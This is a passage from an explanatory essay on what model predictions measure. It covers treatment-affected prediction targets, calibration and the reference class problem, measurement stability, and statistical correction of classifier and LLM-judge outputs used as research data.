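Testing these predictions is difficult too, because the right answers are themselves estimates. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) deals with statins, drugs that reduce the risk of heart disease. To test predictions of untreated risk, it estimates how long people who started taking statins would have gone without illness if they hadn't. It then compares the predictions with those estimates. Suppose someone on statins has a 3% yearly risk of a heart attack. If statins reduce the risk by a quarter, the untreated risk is 4%, and if they reduce it by 40%, it is 5%. If a model relies on the same wrong figure as the test, it would pass. The paper also distinguishes the risk of a person who remains untreated from the risk if doctors "do nothing", and models differ in which of the two they estimate.

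Sometimes the outcome that decision makers want to know is never observed. When doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient after a cardiac arrest because they expect her not to recover, she dies, and nobody learns whether she would have woken up. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about such patients as labels. The guesses may be wrong, and experts disagree about the same patient. A model that agrees better with the experts on these cases may do worse on patients whose outcome is known, and the paper treats the balance between the two as a choice that depends on the clinical harm from each kind of failure. That is reasonable, but agreement with experts shows only that the model reproduces their expectations, and similar expectations led doctors to withdraw life support.

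### Users with different questions

Patients, doctors, administrators, insurers and policymakers may each specify a target differently, so Tal recommends consulting all of them about what the prediction is for. Even "the same care" can mean several things. If asthmatics survive partly because they seek help sooner, someone has to decide whether arriving early is part of their care or a fact about them. A doctor already seeing a patient can't change when he arrived, so she should take the timing as given. A health service planning a campaign to bring people in sooner needs to know how much difference the timing makes. Often the simplest solution is to produce a separate score for each question, but consultation matters more when a hospital uses a single score to decide who gets a bed.

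Some users do want the actual outcome. Caruana (2022), in slides for a talk, calls the model with the asthma pattern a good one for health insurers, although it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer that expects hospitals to keep sending asthmatics to intensive care should use 5%, not 20%. Tal accepts matching the labels as an internal check on a model, and thinks it may be enough for low-stakes uses such as shopping recommendations. But whether the decision will change the care seems to matter more than how high the stakes are. A hospital manager estimating next year's deaths under current practice needs the actual rate, however serious an error would be, while a doctor there who is deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen if she sent the patient home.

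*Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a review, finds that most available models in its field estimate how patients will do under the care they already get. It warns doctors not to treat the models as validated tools for choosing a therapy, because a high predicted risk doesn't establish that any particular treatment would lower that risk.

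## Is a well-calibrated risk score a calibrated measurement?

Even if a hospital's labels record exactly what its doctors want to know, the doctors can still ask whether 0.3 is the right score for a particular patient. Developers usually answer by checking whether about 30% of the patients who scored 0.3 turned out to be ill, and they call a model that passes this check calibrated. Machinists call a caliper calibrated when they have compared it with gauge blocks. The shared word makes it easy to assume that a calibrated score gives a patient's risk the way a calibrated caliper gives a rod's length.

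### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Unlike a machinist with her gauge blocks, a hospital has no reference patient with a known risk of 0.3, because each patient's outcome is a 1 or a 0. Developers therefore compare scores with outcomes across groups. If Y is 1 for people who have the outcome and 0 for everyone else, a model is calibrated when

P(Y = 1 | score = s) = s

for every score s that it gives. For example, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 must have the outcome.

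Few patients get exactly the same score, so developers sort the scores into bins. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients.

| Scores | Patients | Average score | Share with the outcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 600 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Above 0.5 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of patients. Here it is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.032. The result depends on the choice of bins. With all 1,000 patients in one bin, the average score is 0.22 and the share with the outcome is 0.212, so the same model has an ECE of 0.008.

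Developers can often fix a badly calibrated model without retraining it. In 1999 John Platt proposed a method for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw outputs are not probabilities. It converts the raw output z into the score 1/(1 + e^(−(az + b))), with a and b chosen to fit outcomes in a separate set of records. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time were often overconfident, and that temperature scaling, a simpler method that divides z by a single number T, worked well. With T = 2, for example, a z of 2.2 becomes 1.1, and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.75.

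This is a lot like correcting a caliper, but "calibrated" means different things in the two fields. For a metrologist, the overconfident network is calibrated once someone has documented that its 0.90 should be read as 0.75, whereas for a computer scientist it is calibrated only when its scores match the observed frequencies. If 40% of a hospital's patients have the outcome, a program that gives everyone 0.4 is perfectly calibrated in the computer scientist's sense, even though its scores don't distinguish patients at higher risk from those at lower risk.

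The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the risk score and y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. It penalises a program that gives everyone 0.4, even if that score is calibrated. The expected penalty for a calibrated score p is p(1 − p), so this program gets 0.24. A program that gave 1 to everyone with the outcome and 0 to everyone else would get 0.

### How sure language models say they are

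A language model can state a probability in words when asked how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some questions needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

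Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always said 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, got 0.367. Its stated confidence was usually either about 25% or more than 80%, and it was badly overconfident on the spatial and word questions. The developers of these models have since released stronger ones, so the ranking is out of date.

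ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the models with the lowest Brier scores the best calibrated, but the Brier score also rewards getting answers right. A model that is right 90% of the time and always says 100% gets 0.10, although it is overconfident. The random guesser is perfectly calibrated and gets 0.1875. The signed gap between confidence and accuracy is more informative here. It shows that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. On the unknowable ones, the stronger models said 25% but were right far more often than that.

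A model's stated confidence may have little connection to the internal processes that make its answer right or wrong. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that stated confidence is only more generated text, because training teaches a model how people talk when they feel sure but not how reliable such talk is. This fits the small models in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), which have 3 to 9 billion parameters and report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, because that model's stated confidence clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

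*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it examined contained well-calibrated information about whether their answers were correct, encoded as a direction in their internal activations. The direction for stated confidence was nearly perpendicular to it, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. This is like a thermometer with a good sensor and a display connected to something else. Steering the stated confidence towards the internal estimate reduced the calibration error considerably.

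Even a perfect result on these 200 questions would not show that a model's "80%" is right 80% of the time on medical questions, or on the question someone is asking now. Patient risk scores have the same limitation.

### Two perfect models that disagree

Suppose two features, A and B, divide patients into four groups of equal size. One developer builds a model that uses only A, and another builds one that uses only B.

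| Group | Share with the outcome | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A only | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Half the people with A have a rate of 0.8 and half have a rate of 0.4, so a score of 0.6 is exactly right for people with A as a whole. The same reasoning applies to the other scores, so both models are perfectly calibrated. Both have a Brier score of (0.24 + 0.16)/2 = 0.20 and an AUC of about 0.71. These checks give no reason to prefer either model, even though the two models' scores differ by 0.4 for half the patients.

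Calibration also depends on the mix of patients. If three quarters of the people with A in another hospital also have B, the rate among people with A is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70. The first model's 0.6 is then too low, even though the rate in each of the four groups is the same as before.

Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, gives a simpler example. Three of six patients will have the outcome. A method splits the six into a high-risk group of three, two of whom will have it, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom will. There are nine ways to do this, because there are three ways to choose the two high-risk patients who will have the outcome and three ways to choose the one who won't. All nine splits are equally well calibrated, but every patient is high-risk in some of them and low-risk in others.

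This happens with real patients too. Stern describes a 1995 study by Stanley Lemeshow and colleagues, who applied two models of the risk of dying in intensive care to 11,320 patients. The models were similarly well calibrated and similarly good at separating those who died from those who survived. On average their estimates differed by only 0.01, but the standard deviation of the difference was 0.17. For 19.8% of patients the two estimates were more than 20 percentage points apart. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, with only three in common. Lemeshow and colleagues concluded that such models were suitable for comparing intensive care units but not for deciding an individual patient's care.

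### Whose risk is it?

In 1693, Edmond Halley published a table of how many people of each age were alive in Breslau. He used it to estimate the odds that someone of a given age would die within a year, and to work out what a life annuity should cost (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*). The table has 445 people aged 40 and 436 aged 41, so about 2% of 40-year-olds died each year.

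Besides being a 40-year-old in Breslau, Alice was a woman, a baker and perhaps someone with a cough, and each of these classes had its own death rate. John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any individual belongs to indefinitely many classes. Hans Reichenbach named this the problem of the reference class. When a doctor says "Alice's risk", it isn't clear which class's rate the doctor means.

Richard von Mises thought that Alice had no individual probability of her own, and called assigning one "total nonsense". Stern takes a similar view and recommends always stating the probability of a heart attack given a particular list of risk factors. The score is then a claim about a well-defined quantity, the rate of heart attacks in a class of people who share those factors. But a doctor who accepts this still has to choose a class for Alice when she asks what to do.

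Reichenbach's advice was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For people with both A and B, that means using 0.8 instead of 0.6, which seems right. But narrow classes contain few people. If four of the ten people in a class had the outcome, the standard error of that 40% is about 15 percentage points. The advice also doesn't determine which class to use when one hospital has recorded only A and another only B, because neither class contains the other.

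Someone who believes in objective chances can say that Alice has a real risk of her own, which the score estimates, and that models with more information come closer to it. But a third feature might divide the people with A and B into some with a rate of 1.0 and others with a rate of 0.6, in which case nobody's chance would be 0.8. And if the facts about Alice's body and surroundings settle what will happen, her chance was always 0 or 1. Nobody can test whether Alice has a risk of her own from her case alone, because that would require repeating her next year many times from the same starting point.

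The number might instead express how strongly to expect the outcome, given certain information. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) follows the statistician Philip Dawid in distinguishing two perspectives. The "group to individual" perspective derives a person's probability from a class, while the "individual to group" perspective starts with a probability for each person and averages them to find a class's rate. The second perspective avoids choosing a class at the start, but checking calibration still requires choosing one. For example, a forecaster who says 0.6 about Alice can be right on average about people with A but wrong on average about bakers.

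*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". It treats probabilities as the outputs of prediction methods. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets of cases, so people can choose one they expect to be calibrated on the sets they care about. This is useful to a hospital planning how many beds it needs, but less helpful to an individual patient, whose risk score then depends on which set of patients the hospital cares about.

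The same gap appears in debates about fairness. Suppose B means being over 60. Among people who score 0.6 on the model that uses only A, the outcome rate is then 0.8 for older people and 0.4 for younger ones. Many computer scientists would say that the score means something different for the two age groups and that developers should calibrate it within each. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that supporters of this idea give no argument for inferring what one person's score means from a fact about a group. After calibration by age, people with the same score could still have different outcome rates depending on whether they smoke. Developers can calibrate a model on many overlapping groups at once, but only on groups that their records identify and that contain enough people.

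*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* offers a partial solution. When two models disagree about many people, the disagreement identifies a group on which to test them. For patients with only A, one model predicts 0.6 and the other 0.2, but the recorded rate is 0.4, so both are wrong about that group. Correcting both models wherever they disagree gives scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for the four groups. The Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.18, and the models now agree about everyone.

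They agree on some wrong numbers, though, since 80% of the people scored 0.6 have the outcome and none of those scored 0.2 do. In this example an ordinary calibration check would catch the errors, and correcting them would give the true rates, with a Brier score of 0.16. But the whole procedure requires records that contain both A and B for the same people, and it doesn't account for any feature that neither model uses.

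### Scores that only rank

A hospital that offers extra help to the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores needs only the order of the scores. It could square every score, turning 0.6 into 0.36 and 0.3 into 0.09, and still pick the same people. This use treats the score as ordinal, so a score twice as high doesn't imply twice the risk. Squaring wouldn't change the AUC either, because the AUC depends only on order. Temperature scaling also preserves the order, so it can't improve the hospital's selection.

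Calibration fixes a score's numerical values. Squaring a calibrated 0.6 would make it wrong, because 60% of patients with that score have the outcome, not 36%. Measurement theorists call this an absolute scale because it allows no change of numbers, not even a change of unit. The outcome is therefore twice as common in a group scoring 0.6 as in a group scoring 0.3. For individuals, even the order can be uncertain, because the model that uses A ranks someone with only A above someone with only B, and the other model does the reverse.

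### Measurement stability

Disagreement between equally good models is central to Žliobaitė's *What Do Learned Models Measure?*. She thinks it is mostly harmless when people use models to predict, but that it matters when they treat the outputs as measurements. Her test is called measurement stability. It applies to all the models that a training and testing procedure would accept as measuring the same quantity, which she calls admissible realisations. They might differ in their training sample, their inputs or their random starting point. The measurement is stable if, for any two such models m₁ and m₂,

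m₁(φ₁(o), c) ≈ m₂(φ₂(o), c)

for every observation o and every context c in which the quantity keeps its meaning. Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the steps that turn the observation into each model's inputs. The sign ≈ allows for harmless changes of scale, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Stability requires that the score stay the same when the model changes but the quantity being measured does not, so no test on a single model can establish it. It differs from the more familiar requirement of robustness, which concerns how one model responds to varied inputs. In the example of the four groups above, the scores are unstable if a hospital's procedure allows either A or B as the input. If the procedure requires A, every retrained version gives the same scores, 0.6 or 0.2, and the scores are stable, although the choice of A may have been arbitrary. Stability therefore depends on which choices the procedure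 leaves open. It is also not sufficient for measurement, since a program that always gives 0.4 is stable, and Žliobaitė agrees that measurements must also be accurate.

Žliobaitė's experiment uses public data from an air-quality device that stood beside a road in a polluted part of an Italian city in 2004 and 2005. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Air Quality* (2016) describes the device's five metal-oxide sensors, whose responses drifted over time and were affected by gases other than their targets. She trained two linear models to estimate air temperature. Both used relative and absolute humidity, but model A added the sensors meant for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, while model B added those meant for hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. She trained them on the first 60% of the records, skipped the next 20% and tested them on the last 20%.

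The two models had similar average squared errors, both in training and on the later data. Their error ranges contained the true temperature about equally often, and adding noise to the inputs worsened both by a similar amount. But the difference between their outputs varied systematically with the true temperature, whereas random errors alone would have scattered the differences around zero at every temperature. Žliobaitė concludes that the measurement is not well defined, and that her framework does not justify calling one model valid and the other invalid.

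The experiment is small, with two linear models and one dataset, and her code discards every hourly record with a missing value. Calvin University's *Time Series Modeling and EDA*, a course notebook on the same data, shows that only 914 of the 9,357 records, or 38 days' worth, include a reference value for hydrocarbons. Neither model uses that value, but the code still discards every record without it. That leaves at most 548 records for training and 183 for testing.

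A modest difference in accuracy can also produce this kind of pattern, because the outputs of linear models tend to be closer to the average than the true values are. If one model accounts for 90% of the variation in temperature and another for 85%, then when the air is 20 degrees warmer than average, their outputs will typically be 18 and 17 degrees above average. The gap between the outputs grows with the temperature, although both models may be reasonable approximations.

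The two humidity readings determine the temperature without any gas sensor. Relative humidity is the amount of water vapour in the air as a share of the most it can hold, and that maximum depends on temperature. In the first record that Calvin University prints, relative humidity is 48.9% and absolute humidity is 0.7578, which matches the water vapour pressure in kilopascals. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a maximum of 1.55 kPa, which air reaches at about 13.6 °C, the recorded temperature. The calculation works equally well for the next two records. Because the relation is curved, a linear model can only approximate it, and each model uses its own gas sensors to reduce the remaining error. Žliobaitė accepts that the data determine the temperature and says that only the learned method of calculating it is underdetermined.

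### Larger studies

In 2022 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described many machine-learning procedures as underspecified, meaning that they can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. In one example, models that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs differed only in their random starting points. They did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The related term "predictive multiplicity" refers to cases where models of similar accuracy give conflicting predictions about the same people.

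*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020) compared 19 models for predicting the risk of heart disease and stroke, using the records of 3.6 million patients at 391 general practices in England. Health Exec's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction* reports that all 19 performed well enough at the population level. Their predictions for individuals could differ widely. For patients with a risk of 9.5% to 10.5% on a conventional calculator, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) predicted risks of 2.9% to 9.2%, and a neural network predicted risks of 2.4% to 7.2%.

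These differences could change people's treatment. According to the University of Manchester's *Revolutionary algorithms underestimate risk to patients*, 223,815 patients had a risk above 7.5% on QRISK, a calculator that English doctors use. The machine-learning models would have put 57.8% of them below that level.

Part of the reason was a correctable mistake. Patients often leave a practice before the study period ends, which statisticians call censoring, and many machine-learning methods ignore it. Suppose 10% of 1,000 patients will have a heart attack within ten years, evenly spread over that time, but half the patients leave after five years. The practice records 50 heart attacks among those who stay and 25 among those who leave. A model that counts everyone else as healthy will estimate a risk of 7.5% instead of 10%. QRISK takes censoring into account.

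### Don't thermometers disagree too?

One objection to Žliobaitė's experiment is that it shows only that her models were unfinished. Mercury and alcohol thermometers can read 50 and 44 in the same bath, but people corrected the instruments, and nobody now concludes that temperature is not well defined. Her examples partly support the objection, since one could replace both linear models with the humidity formula and adjust the heart models for censoring. She would probably reply that nobody would have known to look for a correction without comparing several models. She recommends deliberately training several and giving up a little accuracy for better agreement.

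The objection is weaker for risk scores. One table can convert any alcohol thermometer reading into a mercury one, but no table can convert the scores of the model that uses A into those of the model that uses B, because when the first gives 0.6, the second gives 0.6 for some patients and 0.2 for others. In Lemeshow's study, subtracting the average difference of 0.01 would have removed almost none of the disagreement. A temperature model can also be checked against a good thermometer at any hour, but a patient's record shows only whether the outcome occurred.

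One can decide that the two models measure different quantities, as one can with two instruments that disagree. The first model estimates the rate among patients with A, the second estimates the rate among patients with B, and both are right. Each quantity is definite enough to measure once someone specifies the hospital, the period and the outcome. If 300 of 500 patients with A had the outcome, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or about 0.022. The hospital could then report a rate of 0.60 ± 0.04 for patients like those 500, which has the form of an ordinary measurement result.

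The ± 0.04 is the uncertainty about the group's rate and doesn't limit how far any member's risk may be from 0.60. If Alice has A, a doctor who tells her that her risk is 0.60 ± 0.04 makes it sound much more settled than it is. A test for B would change the figure to 0.8 or 0.4.

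## Can model outputs replace measurements as research data?

A hospital that reports a rate of 0.60 ± 0.04 for patients with feature A has counted real outcomes, but many researchers count a model's outputs instead. For example, a political scientist who can't read all of her 10,000 online comments has a program classify each one as toxic or harmless, then analyses the program's answers as if she had read the comments herself. If the program's mistakes lean one way, or are more common for some kinds of comment than for others, they don't cancel out, even over so many comments.

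### Finding a difference that isn't there

Suppose 10% of comments are toxic, whether or not the writer mentions their ethnicity. The program catches 80% of toxic comments in both groups, but wrongly flags 20% of harmless comments that mention the writer's ethnicity and 5% of harmless comments that don't.

| | Comments | Toxic | Toxic and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
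| Mention ethnicity | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 180 | 26% |
| Don't mention it | 9,000 | 900 | 720 | 405 | 12.5% |

The program classifies 92% of the comments correctly, but anyone who trusts its answers will wrongly conclude that people who mention their ethnicity write toxic comments twice as often as people who don't. The difference of 13.5 percentage points has a standard error of only 1.4, so it would pass any ordinary significance test. Collecting more comments would make the false result look more certain.

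TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, found a milder version of this in Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. They ran it on 448,000 comments from news sites that people had already labelled. Perspective agreed with the human labels 92% of the time, but it was more likely to mistakenly call a comment toxic if the writer disclosed their race or ethnicity, though only weakly (a correlation of 0.12). A regression on Perspective's labels still showed that comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, while a regression on the human labels showed no detectable relationship.

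Classification errors can make real effects look larger as well as smaller, although many researchers believe they can only shrink them. In simple cases, they do shrink them. If a program catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones in both of two groups, true shares of 30% and 10% become 27.5% and 12.5%, and the difference falls from 20 points to 15. But in a regression with several explanatory variables, even random errors can exaggerate an effect. If a researcher controls for toxicity using a noisy classifier, she removes only part of its influence, and the rest shows up in the estimated effects of variables correlated with toxicity. When errors also depend on the outcome, the estimated effect can even have the wrong sign, as it did in one of TeBlunthuis and colleagues' simulations with a classifier that was 74% accurate.

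They also reviewed 48 studies that used such classifiers. Of these, 85% reported how well the classifier performed, 19% said explicitly that misclassified texts might introduce error, and one study corrected for it. An accuracy figure does little to protect readers from this error because it doesn't show which cases the classifier gets wrong.

### Correcting the average with 500 labels

The main remedy is to measure a small random sample by a method that researchers trust, such as careful reading by trained coders, and to use it to estimate the program's average error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave a general version of this approach. For an average, the estimate is

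average output on the unlabelled cases + average of (label − output) on the labelled cases.

Suppose the program classifies 30% of 10,000 unlabelled comments as toxic. Coders read another 500 comments and classify 27% of them as toxic, while the program classifies 31% of the same 500 as toxic. The estimated share of toxic comments is 0.30 + (0.27 − 0.31) = 0.26.

The standard error depends on how often the labels and outputs differ. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the exact variance for yes-or-no labels. If the coders and the program disagree about 14% of comments, the standard error is

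√((0.14 − 0.04²)/500 + 0.30 × 0.70/10,000) ≈ 0.017.

The 500 labels alone would give 0.27 with a standard error of 0.020. By the same formula, it would take about 660 labels to match the precision of the combined estimate, so the program's 10,000 answers improve the estimate as much as roughly 160 extra labels would. That saving is useful, but small relative to the number of answers.

A poor program can make the estimate worse. If it disagreed with the coders about 25% of comments, the standard error would be 0.023, and the researcher would do better to ignore the program. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting how much the outputs count:

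estimate = average label + λ × (average output on unlabelled cases − average output on labelled cases).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses the labels alone. In the example with 14% disagreement, the best λ is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 0.264 with a standard error of 0.015.

Survey statisticians have long used the basic formula, which they call the difference estimator. It doesn't require the program to be accurate or unbiased, but it does make assumptions about the labelled cases:

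- They are a random sample from the same population as the others. If all 500 comments came from one news site, the program might make different errors elsewhere.
- The program didn't learn from them. Otherwise its errors on them would look too small.

When no ready-made model exists, researchers have to use the same set of labels both to train a model and to correct its predictions. Zrnic and Candès (2023) developed a method for this case in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* and found that it gave more precise results than setting aside a fixed part of the labels for training.

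### Choosing which cases to label

A random sample of 500 comments from the first example would include only about 50 that mention ethnicity, too few to compare well with the rest. The researcher would do better to label 250 from each group. A comment that mentions ethnicity then has a 1 in 4 chance of being labelled, and any other comment has a 1 in 36 chance.

Design-based supervised learning allows for such unequal chances. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, designed it for regressions in which the outcome comes from a model. They first use the labelled documents to fit a second model, which predicts the expert's label from the original output and other known facts about the document. If a document had probability π of selection for labelling, its corrected outcome is

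- prediction + (label − prediction)/π if an expert labelled it, and
- the prediction alone if nobody did.

For example, a toxic comment might have a true label of 1, a prediction of 0.3 and a probability π of 0.05 of being labeled by an expert. If an expert labels it, its corrected outcome is 0.3 + 0.7/0.05 = 14.3, and otherwise it is 0.3. A toxicity of 14.3 makes no sense for a single comment, but the average over repeated sampling is 0.05 × 14.3 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 1, the true label. This works for any prediction, however biased. A regression on the corrected outcomes therefore gives valid results in large samples, as long as the researcher knows every π, none of them is zero, and she has the whole collection of documents at the start.

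Egami and colleagues tested the method on many collections that experts had already labelled. In one, a language model judged whether texts were misinformation and was right 78% of the time. When they used the model's labels alone to estimate the share of misinformation, their 95% intervals contained the true share in less than 1% of trials. With a correction based on 100 expert labels, the intervals contained it in 96% of trials. The correction also reduced the typical error from 9.2 percentage points to 4.3, while using the 100 expert labels alone gave an error of 5.0. On a toxicity collection, where the model was right only 57% of the time, the correction barely improved on the expert labels alone, with a typical error of 4.9 points instead of 5.0.

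Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference on logistic regressions with four collections of texts. Design-based supervised learning usually came closer to the result experts would have produced by labelling every text. But on a collection about misinformation, it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and the expert labels alone, and the researchers couldn't find out why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

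### What metrologists would report

Metrologists have started with the uncertainty of a single output. The framework for classification models from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, discussed earlier, would give each class a probability and extend the official guidance on uncertainty to cover such results. When a model's output is a quantity, metrologists can calculate how uncertain inputs affect it, using the same rule as for the machinist's caliper. That rule assumes the learned formula is correct, so it can't show that the formula is biased.

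Uncertainties about single outputs can mislead a researcher who wants an average. Suppose the program gives every comment a 0.30 probability of being toxic, and she treats its errors as independent. The average over 10,000 comments then seems uncertain by only √(0.3 × 0.7/10,000), or about 0.005. The corrected estimate of 0.26 differs from 0.30 by almost nine times that amount, because the program tends to err in the same direction.

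In a metrologist's terms, the 500 labelled comments calibrate the program, and the −0.04 is a correction for systematic error. An uncertainty budget for the 0.26 would include 0.0166 from the correction and 0.0046 from the sample of 10,000 comments. Classifying a million more comments would hardly change the combined uncertainty of 0.017, while labelling another 500 would reduce it to about 0.013.

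### Language models as coders

Researchers can now have a language model label texts by giving it a sentence or two of instructions, without first training a classifier. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 social-science studies. The team then used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if human labels led to a different one, which happened for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and half with the smallest. Relying on the models' labels led them to miss real effects more often than to find false ones.

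Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and a model's labels give 0.051, the result is no longer statistically significant, although the evidence is nearly the same. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but they also occurred far from it. Samples of 1,000 human labels, used alone, still led to the wrong conclusion about 20% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones would probably do better, since larger models made fewer errors in this study. But high accuracy didn't guarantee correct conclusions, since labels that scored 0.93 out of 1 on a common accuracy measure still led to wrong ones about half the time on one task.

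A dishonest researcher could also choose the model and the wording of the instructions to get the result she wants. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and instructions produced a significant effect. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to a model and instructions in advance and report every combination they try. Correction also helps, because the corrected estimate is designed to match the result human coders would have produced, whatever the instructions.

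The team tested design-based supervised learning and a related method from *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024), which uses the model's confidence to decide which texts people should label. Both greatly reduced false positives, and the second brought them down to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But both missed real effects much more often than analyses that mixed human and model labels without correction, in some cases by as much as 60 percentage points. This is mostly because a hundred labels leave a lot of uncertainty about the model's errors, which the corrected confidence intervals include and an uncorrected analysis ignores.

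### Language models as judges

Developers use language models to mark other models' answers, or to choose the better of two. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 such judges in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons that human experts had already judged, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 85% of the time. Some agreement occurs by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead:

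κ = (agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Gemini's kappa was only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps between percent agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of this one. If the judge and the experts each chose either answer half the time, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Ties may explain some of the remaining gap, because the 85% excludes comparisons that the experts called a tie and the kappa presumably includes them.

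Judges that did well on one test could do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. A judge's verdicts could also be reliable without being valid. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated their own verdicts but were strongly influenced by the order of the answers. Qwen favoured the same position about 69% of the time, even though the test presented each pair in both orders.

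Newer judges seem to have largely overcome position bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) found almost none in the five 2026 language-model judges it examined. But all five showed verbosity bias, a tendency to be swayed by an answer's length, while Norman and colleagues had found very little of it in any of their 21 judges. Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Norman and colleagues correlated verdicts with the difference in length between ordinary answers, which also differ in quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) instead compared answers with padded versions of them. Gemini and Llama models preferred the padded versions, Claude preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models judging answers about images also tend to give their own answers higher marks.

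Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

Human labels can correct a judge's average, as they can a toxicity classifier's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If a model is right 25% of the time, the judge will accept 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 45% of its answers. Solving this equation for the true accuracy gives

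accuracy = (share accepted + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1),

and (0.45 − 0.3)/0.6 returns the correct 25%.

The 1978 formula still works when the labelled answers come from an easier test, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same on both tests. Suppose people label a set in which half the answers are correct, and the judge accepts 60% of them. Prediction-powered inference then subtracts 10 points from the judge's 45% and gets 35%, which is 10 points too high. The 1978 formula gets the correct figure of 25%.

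On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, this correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models that Lee and colleagues studied, but the intervals were wide, at 18 to 27 percentage points. Lee and colleagues also estimated the error rates of seven judges on this task and concluded that the human votes alone would give a more precise answer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, a corrected judge did better than human labels alone.

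Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model tested. The denominator of the formula, 0.6 in the example, measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. For biology questions, one judge had a value of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any mistake in the numerator by about eleven. In Fiedler's tests, sharing error rates between two models could make the worse model appear better with high confidence.

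### Correct according to whom?

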